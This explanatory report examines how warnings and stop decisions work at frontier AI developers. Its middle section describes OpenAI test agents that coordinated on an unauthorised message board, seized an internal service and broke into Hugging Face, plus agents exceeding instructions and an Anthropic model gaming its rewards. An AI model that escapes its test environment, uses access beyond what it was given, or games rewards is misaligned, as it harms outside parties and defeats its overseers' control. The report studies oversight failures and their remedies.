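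The first request referred to OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. According to The Information, this got the company into trouble in May 2024, and whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. OpenAI dropped the policy and later introduced a new whistleblowing policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. Both companies have nevertheless lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. California has since passed such a law for frontier developers.

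All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. If they were right to be cautious, an informal culture in which anyone could start a project had not made it safe to criticise the company in public.

### Channels that staff may not know about

A new policy helps only if staff know about it and believe that it works. Some insiders have told campaigners that they don't know their company's whistleblowing procedures, and one felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channel. A few remarks can't show how common these views are, but companies could easily miss the discomfort about asking, because a count of visits to a whistleblowing page leaves out employees who stayed away for fear of being noticed.

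The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has tried to collect better evidence. In June 2026 it was running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asked what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

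The survey will probably not settle whether structure matters. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but it rules out the comparison between companies that would be most useful here. People who distrust their employer may also be especially keen, or especially afraid, to take part in a survey by a whistleblowing charity.

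AIWI has also documented its first six named insiders from frontier AI and large technology companies, along with 16 who spoke anonymously. It concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. It also found that in most cases people raised their concerns internally first and went outside the company after that failed.

This pattern fits the older cases Beri and Baker studied, but it doesn't show that internal channels usually fail. Suppose employees raise 100 concerns, the company resolves 90, and five of the other ten reach a journalist. Every public case would then involve an internal failure, even though the channel worked 90% of the time. If the company had resolved only ten, there would be more public cases, but each would still involve an internal failure. Only the company knows how many concerns employees raised, and companies rarely publish that number.

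### A letter that leaders signed too

By July 2026, criticising the pace of AI development had become much more respectable. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier developers warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such work. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that signatures had passed 1,200 by 29 July.

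The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list a day earlier, when 1,134 people had signed (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen.

Employees were hardly defying their company by signing a letter that its chief executive had also signed. The letter asked governments to act and didn't criticise any particular release. It shows that staff could express a general worry about speed, which is much easier than objecting to next week's launch. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer, while others may have worried about a visa or about strangers online.

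The numbers from each company are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's total could be high because its staff are more worried, because they feel freer to say so, or because the company hires people who already worry about AI. OpenAI's 330 signatories were about 7% of its staff. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, thought it too weak, or never got round to signing it.

The signatures do suggest that warnings about the overall pace had reached company leaders, and that some agreed with them. But the signatories said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A better internal channel can't solve that problem, because the leaders have already heard the concern. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that each company can still slow its own work, even though none can slow the others. Leaders also have an obvious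 interest in believing that they have no choice. A warning about a particular model is different, because a company can hold that model back without an international agreement.

### Two resignations and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked on the early stages of training models and had also been at OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in social media posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers had already left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February.

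*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company didn't yet have a plan. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and he stayed at Anthropic. A few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. He also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, though the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind.

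Hubinger's case is better evidence than Coxon's that dissent is safe at Anthropic, because Hubinger had a job to lose and kept it. But he is a senior researcher with a public reputation, and Amodei had been saying similar things. The case of a junior employee who publicly opposed something Amodei wanted would be more informative.

David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He objected in particular to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic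 failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

Coxon and Robinson mainly objected to how their companies, or the whole industry, develop AI. Hotlines and ombudspersons exist to deal with particular acts, such as a falsified test, and have no obvious way to resolve an objection to the company's strategy. An employee who has lost that argument can stay or leave. So a public resignation may happen without the internal channels having failed, because the leaders may have listened, disagreed and had the authority to decide.

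The three dismissals are more troubling for internal reporting, though the facts are less clear. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026) and that it had dismissed them over their handling of sensitive material, not for reporting safety problems (Yicai, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职*, 2026). It hasn't said what the information was. Bot Mutiny found no statement from the researchers in the early coverage, and TechCrunch reported no link between their dismissal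 and Robinson's departure.

Under the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter, much would depend on whether the information concerned a serious risk and whether the three had tried internal routes first. OpenAI's account could be entirely right, since any developer has secrets that would help attackers or rivals. But colleagues have to judge their own risk without seeing the evidence. Some will probably conclude that talking to an outside safety group can end a career. A company that wants them to report internally then has to show them that doing so works.

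### People who leave and people who stay

People who resign are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose one employee in ten thinks the company is dangerously careless, and that these employees are twenty times as likely as the others to resign. About 69% of the people who leave would then think the company dangerously careless, compared with 10% of all staff. Press coverage widens this gap, because people who leave to spend more time with their children rarely write about it publicly.

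People who stay have biases too. They may hold valuable shares and like their colleagues, and those who have spent years on a project have a reason to think it worthwhile. People who leave can usually speak more freely, so their descriptions of specific events deserve attention even though their opinions may be unrepresentative. For instance, Robinson led the work on OpenAI's launch reports and gives a first-hand account of how they were prepared.

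The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes those who would have complained most effectively. AI researchers with good offers elsewhere can leave easily. If the most worried ones keep leaving, a developer might receive fewer warnings each year and believe that its safety was improving.

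### Doubts about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees of several companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

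OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

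These sources describe an open argument, so at least some staff are evidently speaking up inside both companies. The models they are worried about remain unreleased, which could equally mean that leaders are listening or that the companies haven't finished preparing them. The sources also went to a reporter, which suggests that they don't trust the outcome.

Anthropic's last point matters for any right to stop a release. If the company uses a model every day for research but never releases it, a tester who can only block the launch has no say over the most dangerous use. The employees who want to halt training are asking for a decision much earlier, when there may be no finished model to test and less evidence to offer.

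Two dozen sources can show that there is serious disagreement, but not whether 5% or 50% of staff share the doubts. A developer could find out quite easily with a poll. If OpenAI asked a random 400 of its roughly 4,500 employees whether a particular model was safe to release, and nearly all of them answered honestly, it could estimate the share who thought so to within about five percentage points. An outside organisation would probably have to run the poll, since employees who don't trust the hotline are unlikely to trust a questionnaire from the same management.

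## Warnings and stop decisions on record at AI developers

An unreleased model can still harm people outside the company developing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. This is the best-documented missed escalation at an AI developer so far, because OpenAI has published a dated account of what its staff noticed and did.

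### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | What people did | Step of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission | Notice |
| 27 June | On-call staff looked into an automated alert and advised that the test need not stop | Decide |
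| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, shut it down and rebuilt it | Stop |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Restart |
| 19 July | A new alert led responders to start stopping the tests | Notice, then stop |
| 20 July | Staff linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Notice |

OpenAI hasn't said whom, if anyone, the May team told, so people outside the company can't tell whether the warning failed because the team kept it to itself or because someone more senior ignored it.

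By 27 June, the alert had reached the people responsible for responding. They traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were passing messages through the board, but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning or said whether they had the authority to stop the test themselves.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out a shared internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cut off the agents' access and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know it existed or understand what it meant.

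Accounts of the repair differ. The Star's *OpenAI models joined forces months ahead of Hugging Face hack* (2026), which drew on a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers, reported that safety staff had shut the message board down. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the clearing of the board as a "side effect" of rebuilding the service. If the first account is right, staff knew the agents were cooperating and let the tests resume anyway. If the second is right, they erased the clearest sign of the problem without realising it. Either way, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

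The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed, and most of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible only when the two companies compared findings on 20 July.

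### Why nobody stopped the tests for good

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Better monitoring would probably have helped between 8 and 19 July, but poor monitoring can't explain May and June, when people did see something.

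OpenAI puts more weight on how new the event was. Its teams had procedures for safety incidents and for security incidents, but agents that cooperate to escape a test don't fit neatly into either. The response on 5 July supports this explanation. The company closed the holes and withdrew credentials, which is the right response to a human intruder, who may give up and go elsewhere. But this didn't address why the agents wanted to get out, and two days later the company started more of them on many of the same unsolvable tasks. A specialist in AI behaviour might have asked about the agents' motive before anyone restarted the tests.

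Alerts from a hacking test are also easy to dismiss because the models are supposed to be hacking something. The staff on call in June may have seen behaviour that looked only slightly more extreme than the test was meant to produce. Familiarity can weaken a warning in this way, as it did when NASA's managers grew used to damaged booster seals.

Nevertheless, a short halt would have been cheap. Suppose pausing the test for a day would have cost OpenAI $100,000. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the later investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even at the lower figure, and ignoring all harm to Hugging Face, the pause would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing the incident. The staff on duty couldn't have known those numbers, but they could have known that stopping a test is much less serious than stopping a product.

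Unclear ownership is another plausible cause. OpenAI now promises to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work or approve restarting it, which suggests that people had been unsure about both. This inference is uncertain, because companies tend to promise broad improvements after an accident. But it fits fairly well with what happened on 7 July, when somebody let the tests resume. OpenAI hasn't said who that was, or whether that person had heard from the teams that saw the message board.

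There is less evidence for time pressure. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came on weekends, and the outage began on Independence Day, a Saturday, so fewer people may have been available to give a second opinion. The tests also resumed a day after the repairs. But there is no deadline in OpenAI's timeline, and the team in May noticed the activity during an ordinary working week.

OpenAI's loose structure could have caused the failure, since one team's discovery might easily go unheard in a company run as loosely as the one Calvin French-Owen described. But a tall hierarchy can produce the same record, as NASA's did with the worried e-mails about Columbia. OpenAI also had particular leaders in charge of responding to incidents, which is more structure than the word "flat" suggests.

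OpenAI has not said whom the May team told about its finding, if anyone. If the team told a manager who let the matter drop, the chain of command failed. If it posted the finding in a channel where dozens of people read it and nobody replied, diffusion of responsibility would be a better explanation. If it told nobody because the activity looked harmless, the failure came before the company's structure could affect escalation. OpenAI could settle this with a few sentences, and says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

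It may also have been unlucky. If there was an independent 50% chance of a lasting halt in each of May, June and early July, the chance of no lasting halt in any of them was one in eight. A company that faced several such episodes in a year could expect one to end badly even if its organisation had no unusual flaw. The public would hear about that one but probably not the others.

### What the outside investigators examined

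OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work and is mainly about the agents. About 1,200 agents used a message board and roughly 700 joined an attack, some after reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

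The investigation largely did not cover the people at OpenAI. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July. The researchers mostly read agents' records from 7 July onwards, after the decision to resume testing. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope, and the researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account of who noticed and who decided therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

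METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that some of its judgement calls were affected by worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. It isn't fully independent, because it needs the company's permission to come back.

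OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which worked with OpenAI's lawyers. A fuller account may have to come from someone who can demand documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to keep its internal records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers would need to interview staff as well as study models to explain a missed escalation.

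### OpenAI's pause in August

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the cybersecurity test on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved by 23 July. On 29 July it found one more version running and shut that down too. It took nine days to find everything that needed stopping, even during an emergency that involved the whole company. A developer whose teams start projects without telling anyone could expect to take longer.

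On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

OpenAI slowed down for two stated reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the results of tests on Astra, its next major model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this level until it had better safeguards.

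Some of the pause came before the framework, so the framework can't have caused all of it. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, however, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. Outsiders can't tell how much of the pause OpenAI's leaders would have ordered without the framework, or without the breach.

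The finding about Astra was an escalation that worked. The evaluations took a few days, the company reached its conclusion on 6 August, and the public knew the next day. The message board had taken eight weeks to get the same kind of attention. Both warnings arose at OpenAI within three months, so whatever the company's structure is, it doesn't by itself prevent warnings from being passed on. Astra's testers were looking for a danger that the framework had already defined, and someone was waiting for their answer, whereas the team in May had seen something that no threshold described. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because by August everyone at OpenAI had reason to be nervous.

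OpenAI hasn't named the person who ordered the pause. An internal group of safety leaders assesses dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, which leaves the decision with the company's leadership. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision publicly. OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

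Junior staff may have had some influence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the Pacing the Frontier letter, including Roon, a commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both claims are plausible, but Pachocki had signed the letter himself, so it is hard to distinguish the influence of junior staff from that of the leaders' existing views.

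### The September decisions

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. Agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, in one case by posting public information elsewhere on the internet. The agents did not appear to have disclosed anything secret. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

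The company stopped the training on the day the public learned of the incidents, which were weeks old by then. It may have only just finished working out what its agents had done. Or publicity may have prompted the halt after an internal warning had not. If so, staff who wanted a halt would have learned that going to the press is the effective way to get one, which no developer should want them to believe.

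Within days OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. This is the closest case on record to the decision a worried tester would want. Paused training can resume from a saved copy, but a company that withholds a finished model loses sales and may lose customers to a rival.

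The phrase "didn't quite" suggests that the result was close, and structure ought to matter most in close cases. A tester doesn't need courage to object to a model that fails every test, but when the result is marginal, much depends on who sets the bar and whether a tester's doubts count against an executive's confidence. The decision shows that OpenAI can refuse a release, but not how an employee's doubts can lead to a refusal, because nobody has publicly described a junior employee's part in it.

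### Anthropic's smaller stops

Anthropic has documented several stops, most of them before the July incidents. They appear in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trains its models on large numbers of simulated tasks, and some of the stops concerned those tasks:

| When in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | One model's training, which went back to an earlier copy | The model was learning to game its rewards | Three days of training |
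| April | All changes to the training tasks | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than reviewers could check them, and some runs had trained on models' private reasoning by accident | About a month |
| From April | Most new product features | The security team judged that risks were growing faster than defences | About 150 product engineers moved to other work |
| After late July | Tests of hacking ability and the riskier training tasks | Models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold at the end of August |

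In the February case, someone noticed that the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and the company went back to a copy of the model from before this behavior appeared. Nothing had gone wrong outside the company, and the stop set it back only three days.

The events of April show more about who has power. Anthropic says that its security team "proactively directed a company-wide effort" that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their previous work. A specialist group was therefore able to get product teams to stop what they were doing, which is roughly the power Andrew Hopkins wanted safety engineers at BP to have. But senior leaders must at least have agreed, and Anthropic doesn't say what would have happened if they had refused.

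Anthropic's account also includes some missed warnings. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use too long. In the month of the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of its tasks. The reviewers, like OpenAI's on-call staff in June, could stop a valid warning from going further. Alert volume could explain both cases without any fear of a boss, since people who have to judge a long list of alerts, most of them perhaps mistaken, will dismiss some real ones.

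The company has also restricted a release, offering its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding software flaws, as Claw Times reports. A restricted release is easier for a company to accept than no release, since the company still has users and learns how the model performs. A worried tester can also request a restricted release as a more modest step than cancellation.

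Anthropic's public position in August was less cautious than its conduct. According to Axios, the company said mid-month that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused part of its training for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because halting some tasks is a much smaller step than halting a model. But an employee who read only the first might have concluded that asking for a pause was pointless.

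### Leaders who agreed

All these stops show that someone at each company can halt work quickly. A loosely run developer might have had no one who could tell every team to stop. OpenAI's August pause covered many teams at once, and a company without central authority would probably have had to persuade each team in turn. But in early July, the people at OpenAI who had the power to stop its tests lacked the information they needed to use it.

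No stop on the public record clearly shows that someone lower down can make leaders stop work they would rather continue. Evidence of that would be a case in which a tester objected, an executive disagreed and the work stopped anyway. In each recorded stop, the leaders either ordered the halt or evidently accepted it.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to binding its leaders, since they had promised years earlier to pause at the critical level. Yet the same leaders could decide whether Astra had reached that level, and the company was already rewriting the document. In February, Anthropic had also softened its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A rule that leaders can revise may still restrain them, because changing it publicly is embarrassing. It also gives junior employees a commitment to cite, which DeepSeek's staff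 appear to lack.

A two-week pause after a notorious accident may also be good for business. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable ones, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies to staff as well as outsiders, because an engineer can't rely on a pause that depends on how the chief executive reacts to recent news.

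On the other hand, a working hierarchy includes leaders who accept good arguments. If testers bring evidence and executives act on it, nobody needs to overrule anyone. The pauses are some evidence that this happened in August, but they are little guide to a future case in which the testers' evidence is weaker, the launch is closer and the rival company isn't pausing too.

### The board that removed Sam Altman

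The best-known attempt to overrule the head of a frontier developer took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

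Warnings from senior staff had helped bring this about. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, based largely on material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. Since even a co-founder with a board seat felt he had to be that careful, an ordinary engineer could hardly have expected to complain about Altman safely.

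The board's decision lasted five days. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The concern reached people with power, who acted on it. Their attempt failed because the board could dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the staff. An AI company without its researchers is worth very little, so the board couldn't resist his return. The freedom to leave may protect someone who speaks up, but here it also gave employees a collective veto over the board.

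That veto had no particular connection to safety. Many employees trusted Altman, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some may have signed because nearly everyone else had. Open opposition also spread quickly among the Palermo students, and it can spread as easily against a safety decision as in support of one.

It isn't clear that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It also concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, a director who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate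 information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, the dispute did bear on escalation, because a board can't judge when to stop work if the safety information it gets is false.

Holding back a model would threaten people much less than removing the chief executive did, because nobody would lose a job or a leader they admired, and the company could release the model later. So the board's defeat in 2023 doesn't prove that a board could never enforce a halt. But the directors gave almost no explanation in the first few days, which left employees to choose between a board they barely knew and a chief executive they worked with. A board that wanted a halt to last would need to immediately show the evidence to staff, including those whose shares would lose value.

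## The written rules of AI developers

On paper, OpenAI's board can now stop a release without dismissing the chief executive. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Most frontier developers have published rules about who makes such decisions, usually in their safety frameworks. The table compares the rules of six developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI come from frameworks published in 2025, which the companies may have revised since. Each entry describes what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does.

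| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Stated right to stop work lower down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Staff on call can end experiments |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, in some cases | None |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Internal councils | Unclear | None |
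| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Board, in general terms | None |
| Meta | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Unclear | None |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |

None of the six gives an ordinary researcher the right to halt a release. The closest is OpenAI's rule for staff on call, which covers experiments and tests.

### OpenAI's advisers and directors

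OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings together safety leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but its technical report on the Hugging Face incident still describes the same arrangement of advisers, leadership and a board committee.

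The advisers therefore have no power to hold back a release if their advice is rejected, much like the colleagues whom a Gore associate consults about a risk below the waterline. Their advice may strongly influence the decision in practice, particularly if ignoring it would look terrible afterwards, but under the framework the chief executive decides how much weight to give it.

Unlike the advisers, the board committee can overrule decisions. Its chair at the time of the restructuring, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and was only an observer on the company's board, which gave him some distance from its commercial plans. But the committee can only overrule a decision it knows about, and under the framework it gets much of its information by requiring reports from leadership. Helen Toner complained that Altman had given the 2023 board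 inaccurate information about safety processes. A committee with a stronger veto could have the same problem unless the advisers can go to it directly.

Ordinary employees can report a suspected breach of the framework through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate. This helps a tester who thinks someone skipped a required test, but it is less useful to one who agrees that the company ran every required test and still thinks the model is too dangerous.

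### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced more specific rules for experiments. They rely on automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and check its actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security:

1. When a monitor flags something, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment.
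3. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The third step reverses the burden of proof that the engineers at Morton Thiokol couldn't meet, so uncertainty leads to a pause. The fourth works like Toyota's assembly line, which stops if the team leader doesn't come.

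The rule requires very little evidence of danger, but an hour's pause is cheap. If halting a test costs $100,000 a day, an hour costs about $4,200, and the pause is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a $4 million incident is above about one in a thousand. The rule would still make sense if most pages were false alarms, provided that staff don't tire of the pages and start dismissing them within a minute.

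OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built the system knowing what the agents had done, and its next incident may look different.

The 30-minute limit also starts when someone is paged. In May, a team noticed the agents' message board on its own. A similar team today would depend on a separate protocol, which OpenAI was still developing when it announced these rules. The protocol will define which behaviours require escalation and how severe each one is. It will also define who joins a response and who may pause or restart work, isolate systems, or tell affected outsiders.

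However, OpenAI promises to identify teams, not individuals. If an alert pages three teams that are all expected to pause the activity, each could wait for another to do it. Naming one person on each shift would make it clear who should act, and OpenAI's internal rota may already do this.

OpenAI describes these changes as "centralizing and strengthening its incident response process". The company is known for letting small groups start projects without permission, yet it responded to its worst incident by defining roles and decision rights. But the new rules also give some power to junior staff. An on-call engineer can end an experiment without asking a vice-president, much as a sailor can halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier. Because leaders write the rule centrally and let junior staff use it, Perrow's conflict between centralised and decentralised control may be easier to manage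 for decisions to stop work than for other decisions.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic makes its main decisions about catastrophic risk through documents called Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft each report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.

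They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust usually only receive this information, but both must approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks.

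That is a sensible place to require more signatures. A company under competitive pressure will find the argument convenient, because it can justify almost any release as long as some rival is equally careless. The weak point is that someone must first judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy doesn't assign that judgement to anyone outside management.

If each approver independently passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, the chief executive and the officer together let through 4% of unsafe models, and adding the board and the Trust cuts that to 0.16%. But all four would rely on the same Risk Report, so a flaw missing from it could get past them all. That makes the internal feedback important, because it may be the only thing the directors receive from people who think the report is wrong.

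The officer's independence is uncertain. The duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, which suggests a veto, but the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It also doesn't require the officer to be free of other responsibilities. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in his position is hard to ignore and understands the models very well. Hopkins would probably object that the person checking the research shouldn't also help lead it.

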